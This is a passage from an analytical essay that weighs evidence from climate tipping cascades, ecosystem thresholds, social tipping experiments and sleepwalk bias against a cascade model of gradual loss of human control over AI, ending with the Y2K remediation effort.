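Wunderling and colleagues describe their model as a "hypotheses generator" and say it is not meant to make predictions of any kind. They present the roles of the tipping elements as the more robust result. In the simulations, the ice sheets, above all Greenland, start most cascades, and the AMOC passes them on. The simulations did not test whether tipping is permanent, because the temperature in them only rose.

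### Nineteen links, graded one by one

The 2009 survey was the only broad assessment of the links until Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*. They covered 19 links, including some with parts of the climate that may not be tipping elements themselves, such as El Niño. They described each link's physical mechanism and judged whether the link stabilizes or destabilizes the element it affects. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they graded their confidence by the amount of evidence and the agreement between studies. They judged 13 links destabilizing, two stabilizing and four unclear.

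No general law makes most links destabilizing. The reasons differ from case to case:

- Meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC. This link has robust evidence and high agreement, although nobody knows how much meltwater would shut the current down.
- A collapsed AMOC would leave more heat in the Southern Ocean, where warm water thins the ice shelves that hold back West Antarctica's glaciers.
- Strong El Niño events bring drought and fire to the Amazon and surface melting to West Antarctica.
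- The loss of Arctic summer sea ice would add 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming over Greenland and the permafrost.

The clearest stabilizing link is that a weaker AMOC would cool Greenland. It would also carry less heat to the Arctic Ocean, which favours sea ice. The AMOC's effect on the Amazon is one of the unclear links. In climate models, an AMOC collapse generally shifts the tropical rain belt south, which dries the northern Amazon and brings more rain to the southern part. Because the southern forests generate most of the rain that the basin recycles, the forest as a whole might become more stable.

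These details are easily lost in retelling. Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of ‘cascading’ tipping points in a warming world* (2025), a guest article by contributors to the review, opens with the example of an AMOC collapse that could kill off the Amazon rainforest and "hasten the melt of the Greenland ice sheet". The review classes the effect on the Amazon as unclear and the effect on Greenland as stabilizing, and the article itself later says that a weaker AMOC could stabilize Greenland.

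A count of 13 harmful links against two protective ones is also weak evidence of the combined effect, because one strong protective link can outweigh several weak harmful ones. The protective link to Greenland acts on the ice sheet that starts most of the simulated cascades.

Wunderling and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from natural fluctuations or gradual change. Applying it to tipping means assuming that the climate is nonlinear enough to tip but linear enough for small effects to scale up, and they say this assumption still needs testing.

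The best evidence that one element can tip another comes from the last ice age. During Heinrich events, the ice sheet over North America released huge numbers of icebergs. The melting icebergs freshened the Atlantic and severely weakened the AMOC, and sediments off the mouth of the Amazon show that savanna spread into the northern rainforest at those times. Researchers have reproduced the main steps in climate models, but they have not identified exactly what set the ice moving. Other episodes are less clear. At the end of one of these cold phases, the ocean circulation, sea ice, Greenland's temperature and the monsoons changed so close together that the dating is not precise enough to show the order. They may have tipped one another or responded to a common cause.

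Wunderling and colleagues conclude that cascades "cannot be ruled out" over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2.0 °C of warming, or sooner if warming exceeds 2.0 °C. They write that a cascade that reorganizes the whole global climate "remains speculative". These statements are compatible, because a possibility that can't be ruled out may still have little evidence behind it.

Better models could make tipping cascades look more or less likely. Simple models that ignore space may overpredict tipping, because a real landscape can change patch by patch. But most of the detailed models behind standard climate projections have no interactive ice sheets, so they could not show a cascade that begins in Greenland even if one were likely.

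Time also matters more than the image of falling dominoes suggests. In the 2021 model, Greenland takes about 4,900 years to melt at 4 °C of warming, and West Antarctica about 2,400. A slow element can cross its threshold temporarily without tipping. In the Carbon Brief article, the researchers estimate a long-term risk of around 15% that at least one of the four elements tips if warming peaks at 2 °C and later settles at 1 °C, and of 66% if it peaks at 3 °C and settles at 1.5 °C. The researchers add that these figures are not projections, but the figures illustrate a point that tends to be missing from cascade arguments about AI, that the outcome depends on how long the pressure stays above the threshold as well as on whether it gets there.

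### One label for unlike processes

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object to the concept itself. In popular use, a tipping point is both abrupt and self-sustaining. Kopp and colleagues argue that climate scientists apply the label to processes that lack one of these traits, or both:

- *Summer sea ice in the Arctic* was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed. It shrinks roughly in line with warming, and in model experiments cited in the 2024 review it grows back within two years of disappearing.
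- *Ice-sheet loss* feeds on itself and is irreversible, but it is slow. People can adapt to several metres of sea-level rise far more easily over many centuries than over one or two.
- *AMOC collapse* has no agreed threshold. A review from 2022 placed it, with low confidence, anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C.

The threshold range for the AMOC is much wider than the 3.5 to 6.0 °C in the 2021 simulations. If the threshold is as low as 1.4 °C, the AMOC might start a cascade instead of passing on one that began elsewhere.

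Kopp and colleagues also question whether the AMOC has a single threshold. If it did, identical emissions should always produce the same outcome, yet in some climate models the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, describe a NASA model in which the AMOC shut down in two of 14 runs with the same medium emissions and recovered in the others. The runs differed only slightly in their starting conditions.

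This finding undermines the idea of a known safe limit more than the idea of tipping. Researchers have interpreted the NASA runs as noise-induced tipping, where chance disturbances tip a system early. Kopp and colleagues accept that the AMOC may be a tipping element in this sense, but argue that no fixed level of emissions or warming separates survival from collapse. If AI systems and societies behaved like this, Kasirzadeh's proposal to track critical thresholds would be hard to carry out, because a system could fail while the measured pressure was still below the threshold.

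Tim Lenton, who led the 2008 paper on the climate's tipping elements, answered the critique in an email to the news site Grist. He said that it misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and could leave readers with the false impression that tipping points don't exist, when they are "well established in both climate and social systems". He has a point about the definition. The 2024 review requires a threshold and self-amplifying feedback, but not speed, and it states that summer sea ice is not a tipping element. But Kopp and colleagues do not deny that ice sheets can pass a point of no return. They want scientists to say separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. A cascade model of AI likewise needs separate evidence for each of its claims. Lenton's claim about social systems also needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence about the climate.

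Kopp and colleagues also question whether tipping language, which climate scientists adopted partly to create urgency, moves people to act. They argue that people respond best to threats that seem certain and close, while climate tipping points are uncertain, global and hard to recognize even as they happen. Governments tend to act after visible disasters, as New York did when it put money into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy. But Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

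They also worry about false alarms. Many people, including some delegates at climate negotiations, have confused the political target of 1.5 °C with a physical tipping point. If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, scientists may lose credibility.

There is little direct evidence about how the language of tipping points affects people. A survey in Britain found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and were more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. In an experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady warming did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. Kopp and colleagues themselves present the harmful effects of the language as hypotheses to test, while Lenton says that in his experience it helps people understand the risk. The experiment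 does little to support either view. Whatever people call it, a danger that nobody can see coming would still be a hard case for reflexive adaptation.

### The Atlantic circulation as a test case

The AMOC is the most closely studied of the fast tipping elements, and three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about its future. In the North Atlantic, warm and salty surface water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps make the water dense enough to sink. A weaker current carries less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres per second.

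Baker and colleagues, in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions. They either quadrupled carbon dioxide or added fresh water to the North Atlantic, roughly as much as melting a third of Greenland's ice in a century would release. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) weakened by 20 to 81% but did not fully collapse in any model. Madge (2025) explains in *Climate change*, a UK Met Office announcement, that winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, and the same amount has to sink somewhere. In most simulations some of it began to sink in the Pacific, but too little to balance the flow, so some sinking continued in the Atlantic.

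In *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening* (2025), Bonan, Thompson and colleagues investigated why some models predict much more weakening than others. They found that the models with a strong present-day AMOC predict the most weakening. In those models, the layers of the North Atlantic are less distinct, so changes at the surface reach deeper water. On average, the models predict a loss of about 8 Sv by 2100, and some predict up to 15 Sv. By comparing the models with ocean observations, they narrowed the expected loss to between 3 and 6 Sv, or 18 to 43%, regardless of emissions.

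Drijfhout and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion using climate projections that run to 2300 or 2500, whereas most stop in 2100. The deep northern circulation shut down in all nine models with such runs under high emissions, and in two of nine under low emissions. In every case, the deep winter mixing that feeds the circulation had collapsed by about the middle of this century, decades before the shutdown.

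Much of the conflict comes from different time horizons. Bonan and colleagues stop at 2100, and Baker says collapse is unlikely in the next 75 years. The shutdowns Drijfhout and colleagues describe come later. René van Westen, one of Drijfhout's co-authors, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a modelling study suggesting that AMOC may be resilient* that Baker's simulations lasted only 150 years, too short to show where the circulation would finally settle.

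The studies also define collapse differently. Stefan Rahmstorf, another of Drijfhout's co-authors, pointed out in the same collection that Baker and colleagues define it as zero or reversed flow below 500 metres. Drijfhout and colleagues count a shutdown when the flow at its former depth of greatest strength falls below 6 Sv and less than 2.5 Sv still moves north below the surface layer. An AMOC that weakened by 81% from 17 Sv to about 3 Sv would still be circulating by Baker's definition but would be well under Drijfhout's 6 Sv limit. The difference is small for Europe's climate, because the wind-driven remnant carries much less heat. Drijfhout and colleagues found that northward heat transport in the Atlantic fell to 20–40% of today's level.

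Researchers still disagree about whether climate models underestimate or overestimate the AMOC's weakening. Drijfhout and colleagues cite evidence that climate models make the AMOC too stable, and note that the projections leave out Greenland's growing meltwater. Bonan and colleagues attribute the largest projected declines to models that misrepresent today's ocean.

The correction by Bonan and colleagues weakens the low-emission result more than the high-emission one. Both models that shut down under low emissions are among the four they identify as having the strongest present-day AMOC, and so as the most likely to exaggerate its decline. The nine that shut down under high emissions include one with a weak AMOC today. Modest weakening by 2100 would not rule out a later shutdown. A loss of 3 to 6 Sv from about 17 would leave 11 to 14 Sv. Every extended run that had fallen below about 10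 Sv by 2100 later shut down, but so did three models still above that level.

Drijfhout and colleagues used the 10 Sv mark to estimate what would happen after 2100 in the many runs that end that year. *Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, 2025) corrected an error in how the paper's last paragraph reported the results. The corrected shares of runs heading for shutdown by 2300 are 70% under high emissions, 37% under medium and 25% under low. These shares describe a collection of models, not the odds of shutdown in the real ocean.

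Even a shutdown of the currents would be slow compared with the usual picture of a cascade. The IPCC calls a change abrupt if it takes less than about 30 years, and Drijfhout and colleagues reject that term for the shutdowns they found. Rahmstorf said in a statement from his institute, PIK, that the currents in the models wind down over 50 to 100 years after the tipping point. He added that the risk may be higher than the models suggest because of the meltwater missing from them.

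None of the three studies simulated a cascade. The projections that Drijfhout and colleagues used leave out Greenland's meltwater, the best-supported link in the 2024 review. Baker and colleagues added fresh water artificially, and never together with the extra carbon dioxide. The AMOC dispute is about whether one system tips, how fast and how far, and it barely addresses what would then happen to the next system.

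### The hothouse warning

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of a global cascade in a stronger form. In *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, they warn that crossing temperature thresholds could set off feedbacks that commit the planet to long-lasting and possibly irreversible heating. The science magazine Eos reports that "hothouse" here means long-term temperatures about 5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Ripple and colleagues list 16 parts of the Earth system that could tip. Ten of these would add to the warming, including Arctic sea ice, whose summer cover is one of Kopp's examples of a misapplied label.

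Wunderling, a co-author, told Eos that there is "no precise answer" to whether humanity is at risk of triggering this path. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who worked on the 2024 review but not on the new paper, called the path unlikely but plausible enough to deserve concern. She added that warming seems to have sped up unexpectedly, which makes scientists wonder whether they are missing something.

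Ripple and colleagues mainly make the precautionary argument that nobody knows where the thresholds are and crossing them could be permanent. That is a good reason to cut emissions but a poor reason to raise one's estimate of how likely a cascade is, because an unknown threshold could be near, distant or nonexistent. Writers on AI risk can make the same precautionary argument, but they would need to distinguish it from the claim that we should expect a cascade.

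### What an AI cascade model can borrow

Climate research lends little support to the argument that if ice sheets and ocean currents can trigger one another's collapse, tightly connected AI systems must be able to as well. The 2018 article that Kasirzadeh cites describes a global reorganization through tipping cascades, a scenario that Wunderling and colleagues call speculative. She also cites the 2008 paper on tipping elements, which, as Kopp and colleagues point out, acknowledged that few tipping points were "convincingly established". Research since then has strengthened the case for some individual elements and links, but climate cascades are still not well enough established to be used as a premise in arguments about other systems.

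Doubts about climate tipping cascades should lower confidence in an AI cascade only for people who relied on the climate example. Those people have lost most of their reason to expect one. Anyone persuaded by blackouts and chains of automated trades has no reason to change their mind, because that evidence never depended on the climate.

Stronger climate evidence would add little support for tipping-cascade models of AI either. Even if researchers proved that a melting Greenland will shut down the AMOC, the mechanism would be fresh water diluting salt water. That would not show whether a faulty AI system at a bank could disable one at a hospital.

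By the same logic, doubts about climate cascades cannot show that AI cascades are impossible. Some differences between the two make AI cascades harder to stop, and others make them easier. Software can pass on an error in seconds, while Greenland's ice sheet changes slowly enough to leave centuries for bringing temperatures back down. But engineers can disconnect a faulty program, whereas nobody can keep Greenland's meltwater out of the Atlantic.

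The method of the 2024 review may be the most useful thing to borrow. The review lists 19 links and gives a mechanism for each, whether it would make matters worse or better, and how strong the evidence is. A comparable list for AI might start with the link from a cloud outage to hospital care. It would also have to include protective links, such as staff who notice the fault and go back to paper.

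## Have sharp thresholds been found in ecosystems and societies?

If sharp thresholds are common in complex systems, ecosystems and societies are good places to look for them. For decades, ecologists have raised the pressure on meadows and small lakes and recorded what happened, an experiment nobody can run on the Atlantic circulation. Economists can look for thresholds in census records, and sociologists can experiment on groups of volunteers. The findings depend heavily on what researchers measured and how much of it they averaged together.

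### Thousands of field results, pooled

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled 4,601 results on how ecosystems respond to human pressure. The results came from published collections of field studies, which the team divided into 36 data sets, each on one question, such as how fertiliser affects plant growth. Each result compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one using a log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the disturbed value to the undisturbed one. It is 0 when the disturbance changes nothing and about −0.69 when it halves plant growth.

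Hillebrand and colleagues tested each data set for the pattern that a threshold shared by many sites should leave. At low pressure, the responses would be small and similar. Around the threshold, some sites would have tipped and others not, so the responses would vary more and might form two clusters.

| Pattern | Data sets that showed it |
|---|---|
| Responses change as pressure rises | 23 of 36 |
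| The spread of responses changes | 8 of 36 |
| Responses form separate clusters | 0 of 36 |

A gradual response would also produce the pattern in the first row. Of the eight data sets in the second row, two showed a narrowing spread and three showed a wider spread only at the strongest pressure. The other three, on the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration, appeared to show a threshold.

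When the team put all the pressures on a common scale, the spread of responses grew only in the top 3.5% of the range. They called this a "sledgehammer effect", because strong enough pressure transforms any system, with or without a threshold. Even at the weakest pressures, responses varied more than fivefold. Hillebrand therefore objects to threshold thinking partly because it makes low pressure look safe. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press notice about the study, he warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook "small gradual changes which sum up to a shifting baseline over time".

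Other ecologists replied that pooled data cannot overturn the evidence from particular places. Thresholds differ between lakes or forests, and a single site's threshold can move as other conditions change, so pooling can hide them. Measurement noise obscures them further. Most of the pooled experiments lasted no more than a few tens of generations of the organisms studied, so they could have missed slow shifts.

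Hillebrand and colleagues had tested part of this reply on simulated data with built-in thresholds. Without noise, their tests found the thresholds even when the positions varied between systems. With moderate noise, the test for clusters stopped working. Their account of the test for spread is inconsistent. In the main text they say it is reliable only for nearly ideal data, unless all systems share one threshold, but in the methods section they say it works well up to moderate noise. If the main text is right, the failure to find thresholds is much weaker evidence that they are absent.

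They conceded less to the objection that the experiments were too short, arguing that the idea of thresholds becomes untestable if researchers can always blame a missing threshold on too short a study. Their results are good evidence against expecting a threshold by default or inferring a safe limit from pooled data, but weak evidence that any particular lake lacks a threshold.

### Averaging out the noise in 902 lakes

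Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two stable states. In theory, a lake with moderate nutrient levels can be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae. Each state maintains itself, because plants hold down the sediment and keep the water clear, while algae block the light that plants need.

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for the two states in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They averaged several summers of data from each lake to reduce the noise. In their simulations of lakes with two states, averaging separated the lakes into clearer clusters but did not improve the fit of a single trend line. When the simulated lakes did not have two states, averaging removed the year-to-year variation and the line fitted better.

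The real lakes behaved like the simulated ones without alternative states. For the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained about 71% of the variation in algae in single years and 84% in the five-year averages. No second cluster appeared. This seriously weakens the argument that noise hides the threshold, since reducing the noise here made the relationship smoother.

However, the study compared different lakes and did not raise and lower the nutrients in a single lake, which would be the direct test for hysteresis. The longest averages also came from only about a ninth of the lakes. A few of the lakes could still have two states, but anyone who argues from lakes to societies can no longer treat the shallow lake as a settled case.

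### Pushing one lake at a time

The best evidence for sharp thresholds comes from experiments on whole lakes. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to cause a shift in a lake and see whether warning signs would appear first. The lake held 39 adult largemouth bass and many small fish that ate plankton. In 2008 and 2009 they added 42 more bass, which produced about 1,300 young. By August 2010 the number of small fish had fallen to the level in a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated.

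The warning signs they looked for arise because a system recovers more slowly from disturbances near a tipping point. In the cubic equation with b = 1, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the resting state. This rate falls from 2 with no pressure (c = 0) to about 0.85 at c = 0.3 and zero at the tipping value, c = 0.385. As recovery slows, the swings grow larger and each day's reading becomes more like the previous day's (rising autocorrelation).

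Carpenter and colleagues found these signs in the lake's chlorophyll, a measure of its algae, more than a year before the food web had finished changing. A statistical test also detected nonlinear behaviour in the lake with added bass but not in the untouched lake next door. The researchers acknowledge that conditions were ideal: they added the bass slowly, measured some variables every five minutes and had a second lake for comparison. They do not know the exact mechanism of the shift and did not test whether it could be reversed. The experiment therefore shows that gradually adding bass can reorganise a food web, but not whether the lake would have stayed in its new state without the extra bass.

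*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes a later experiment in which researchers added nutrients to a lake until warning signs crossed limits fixed beforehand, then stopped. The daily dose was 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, with nitrogen, from 1 June 2015 until 29 June, according to *Time scale of resilience loss* by Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019). After the dosing stopped, the algal pigments fell quickly and the lake came to resemble an untreated one. A third lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. Michael Pace, who led the work, says in the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

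Sceptics and defenders of thresholds can both cite this result. The lake recovered as soon as the extra nutrients stopped, so it showed no hysteresis. Either the team stopped before a tipping point, or this kind of bloom has no tipping point that would trap the lake. Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to a shift from a steady balance to regular swings, which can reverse at the same nutrient level that started it. They contrast it with the slow build-up of the same pollutant, phosphorus, in deep lakes. In their model, the clean state disappears when phosphorus input reaches about 1.0 gram per square metre a year, and a polluted lake is sure to recover only once input falls below about 0.52, a cut of nearly half from the first level.

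The warnings have a mixed record. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* reports six trials, five of which produced blooms, with one to 57 days' notice. In *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) gave the same dose of nutrients to a clear lake and a brown-stained one, and only the clear one bloomed. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* reports that alarms based on larger swings were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in lakes that researchers were pushing towards a bloom as in lakes they left alone. Alarms based on autocorrelation were no more frequent in the lakes under pressure, although rising autocorrelation had helped persuade the team to stop pushing in 2015.

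These experiments worked because the researchers already knew which pressure to raise and which variable to watch, and had another lake for comparison. For societies, knowing which pressure to raise is often the hardest of these conditions to meet.

### Schelling's street and the census

Schelling's segregation model at least has an obvious variable, the mix of households in a neighbourhood. For example, a street might have 11 houses, with ten white families and one Black family that has just arrived. One white family will leave if there is at least one Black family on the street, another if there are at least two, and so on up to ten. Black families buy the houses that come up for sale.

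The family with a limit of one leaves, which brings the number of Black families to two. That drives out the family with a limit of two, and the process continues until no white family remains. Now suppose the family with a limit of three is slightly more tolerant, with a limit of four. The first two families still leave, but the process stops with three Black and eight white families. If the most tolerant white family then moves away for a new job, the fourth Black family arrives, both families with a limit of four leave, and the rest follow.

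The street now has a tipping point at four because of one family's preference. Two streets with almost identical residents could have very different histories, so knowing the residents' average tolerance would not be enough to predict either history.

In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), the economists Card, Mas and Rothstein looked for this pattern in American census data from 1970 to 2000. They estimated each city's tipping point from part of its data, then tested it on the rest by comparing neighbourhoods just below and just above it. In most cities, white population growth dropped sharply at the tipping point, which lay between a 5% and a 20% minority share. Rents and house prices did not change sharply there. Cities whose white residents held more tolerant views had higher tipping points, as Schelling's model predicts.

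In a follow-up, Card and the same co-authors found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents. In the classic account, a neighbourhood ends up either all white or all minority. The threshold seemed to work in one direction only, so a mixed neighbourhood could last as long as its minority share stayed below the threshold.

The economist William Easterly studied the same decades but concluded in 2009 that Schelling's model largely failed when tested. If white families leave once a neighbourhood becomes mixed, mixed neighbourhoods should lose the most white residents. Easterly instead found more white flight from neighbourhoods that had started with a high share of white residents.

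The two findings can both be true, because a curve can have a small jump in one place and a large decline in another. Card and colleagues looked for a jump at one point on each city's curve, while Easterly looked at the shape of the whole curve. Part of Easterly's pattern may also be arithmetic, because a neighbourhood that is 99% white can hardly become whiter. His result still suggests that tipping was not the main reason white families left. Similarly, a real threshold in how people use AI might explain little of the overall loss of control.

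Card and colleagues found jumps by searching for a tipping point in each city separately. If they had assumed one tipping point for the whole country, combining cities that tip at 5% with cities that tip at 20% would have made the change look gradual. This matters for the dispute about ecosystems because Hillebrand's pooled data did not allow a similar search. But the census comes every ten years, so "rapid" in this research means within about a decade.

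### How large a minority can change a convention

Experiments on groups avoid many of these difficulties, because the researchers apply the pressure themselves. In 2018 the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, group members played in pairs, and both partners saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but each group soon settled on a single name.

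The researchers then added people told to use the same new name every time. The old name survived in groups where these committed members made up less than about 25%, but most or all of the others switched in groups where they made up about 25% or more. This is a sharp threshold in human behaviour, though the 25% estimate is based on only ten groups.

A simplified version of the game shows where such a figure can come from. Suppose that ordinary members of a very large group use whichever name they heard more often in their last three rounds. Let c be the share of committed members and x the share of all choices that go to the new name. The chance that at least two of three remembered partners used the new name is 3x² − 2x³, so the group settles where

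x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

The tipping point is one ninth, or about 11%, so the new name stalls at about 17% of choices with 10% committed members but takes over completely with 12%. If people instead go by their last 11 rounds, the tipping point rises to about 24%, because a longer memory makes an old habit harder to dislodge. The 25% figure therefore describes a particular game, and Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to differ between settings.

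Later experiments support the existence of thresholds in games like this better than they support that number. In 2021 the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler had groups play a game in which an established norm gradually became harmful, but anyone who broke with it early was penalized. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it long after a joint switch would have made their members better off. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a naming game with AI language models as the players. Committed minorities could overturn conventions there too, but the share of players they needed varied widely between models.

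In all these games, people gain by doing what others do. Some decisions about AI have the same structure. If most accountancy firms stop checking AI-written audits by hand and cut their prices, a firm that still checks will find it harder to compete. The habit of checking could then collapse quite suddenly. But an engineer's ability to shut down a faulty program does not depend on whether engineers at other firms can shut down theirs. Evidence from naming games therefore applies much less to the parts of human control that rest on access, skill or legal authority than to those that rest on shared habits.

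### From a tipping point to a tipping surface

A 2026 review offers a reason why thresholds are so hard to pin down. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, define tipping by three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not go back by itself. Their test for whether feedback is strong enough is the loop gain, g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces on its way round the loop:

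Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If the gain g is below 1, each round of change is smaller than the last, and the total change is 1/(1 − g) times the original disturbance. A gain of 0.5 doubles the disturbance and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but both processes stop. The change sustains itself only if the gain is 1 or more. A society could therefore suffer badly from AI failures that amplify one another without being near a tipping point.

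Abrams and colleagues agree with critics such as Kopp that talk of a single threshold oversimplifies, and argue that most systems have a tipping surface instead. In their example, the Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees in one climate and collapse after losing a fifth in another, because temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire all shift the threshold. If two conditions matter, the threshold is a line on a graph of their possible values, and adding a third condition makes it a surface.

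They rate thresholds in social systems as the "weakest" of the kinds they compare, and often gradual, because people can see a threshold coming and move it. They say smartphones had reinforcing feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They do credit electric cars with threshold behaviour, but the only evidence in their table is an S-curve. That doesn't justify the rating, because an S-curve appears whenever buyers influence other buyers until few are left to persuade, which can happen without any critical number of buyers.

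A threshold surface fits AI better than a single critical level, because whether people could take back control of a system would depend on how capable it is, how much work they have handed over, how many staff can still do that work, and who has the authority to switch the system off. A country with strong AI and well-practised staff might be safer than one with weaker AI and no staff who can still do the work. Plotting loss of control against AI capability alone could hide a real threshold, just as pooling all American cities might have hidden the jumps in white population growth.

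### Nobody has measured control over AI

In the naming game, anyone can count how many people use each name, but there is no accepted index of human control over AI. That control is divided among firms, governments and individual users, and it can be strong in one place and absent in another. For example, a hospital might be able to switch off its scheduling software within an hour, while its government has no practical way to withdraw an AI system that every hospital in the country relies on.

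Defenders of cascade models can fairly reply that the absence of a measured threshold means little when nobody has measured the right variable. A failed search is stronger evidence against a threshold if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists. If a search that would find a real threshold 80% of the time finds nothing, that chance should fall to about 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance should fall to about 47%. Davidson's study of lakes was a fairly strong search for one particular pattern. Nobody has searched for a threshold in human control over AI, so there is no negative result to count against one.

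The reply defends cascade models against one objection but is not evidence for them. It is also open to Hillebrand's complaint about untestable ideas. Tipping surfaces make that complaint harder to answer, because a defender can always attribute a missing threshold to some unrecorded condition. To avoid this, defenders would have to name the variable and the expected pattern in advance, as Davidson and colleagues did with their simulated lakes.

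Single organisations would be a better place to start than whole societies. A group of hospitals could hold regular drills in which staff run admissions without AI, and record how many patients they process, how much of the work AI normally does, and how many staff have recently done it by hand. If control erodes smoothly, performance in the drills should fall gradually as reliance on AI rises. If there is a threshold, hospitals with only slightly different levels of reliance should split into those that cope and those that do not. The hospitals could then test for hysteresis by handing some of the work back to staff and checking whether performance at each level of reliance returns to what it was before.

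## Do people act in time once they see the danger?

If a hospital's staff failed a drill without AI, the managers would probably respond, perhaps by bringing back regular practice or limiting what the software handles, and the decline the drill revealed would slow or stop. The reflexive adaptation objection applies the same reasoning to whole societies, where people may act before the pressure reaches a threshold.

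### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources. He thinks that in most such cases the catastrophe could have happened, but people worked hard to prevent it.

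He gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. "Without repairs, this dam will burst" can be a sound warning even if the repairs are certain to happen. But because everyone expects some repairs, the warning may alarm nobody, whereas a flat prediction that the dam will burst gets attention. That attention can prompt the repairs that make the prediction false.

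*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on this idea, recommends conditional forecasts instead of a single probability. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the government acts only when the forecast is above 50%. If the forecast is 60%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecast is 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 60%. No single forecast can be accurate, but the pair of conditional forecasts is accurate whether or not the government acts.

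A commenter on that essay pointed out that an accurate single forecast usually exists if people's response grows smoothly with the forecast. If every 10 points of forecast risk prompt enough work to remove 5 points of real risk, a forecast of 40% prompts enough work to lower the real risk from the original 60% to 40%.

Despite this objection, Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 is still valid as a warning about what unchecked AI harms could do. But as a prediction, it needs a reason why people who lived through years of manipulation, cyberattacks and job losses did so little about them.

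Schubert makes a weaker claim than some who use his idea. He regards sleepwalk bias as one reason to worry somewhat less, but one that other reasons may outweigh. People who study existential risk may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warns against cutting back efforts to reduce the risk, since optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, can be self-defeating.

After readers commented on the post, he added five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

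- The catastrophe comes too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily observe it or tell whether it will happen.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out, especially among voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party waits for others to pay.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

Several of these could apply to AI at once. He suspects that people expect some sleepwalking in every case, when there is a lot in some cases and hardly any in others.

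Commenters gave examples of people failing to act in time. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, but many boats left with empty seats. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people wake up to danger more often than forecasters expect, not that they always do. Another commenter noted that testing this claim would require a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to collect. A list of averted disasters may include dangers that were never real, and it leaves out disasters that nobody predicted. For human extinction, the record can contain only successes, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

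### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they risked treating the year 2000 as 1900. The first congressional hearing on the problem took place on 16 April 1996, more than three and a half years before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* records estimates at that time of $30 billion to repair the US government's systems and up to $600 billion worldwide.

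The United States eventually spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion in the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Hundreds of faults still appeared. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual. Technicians corrected most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

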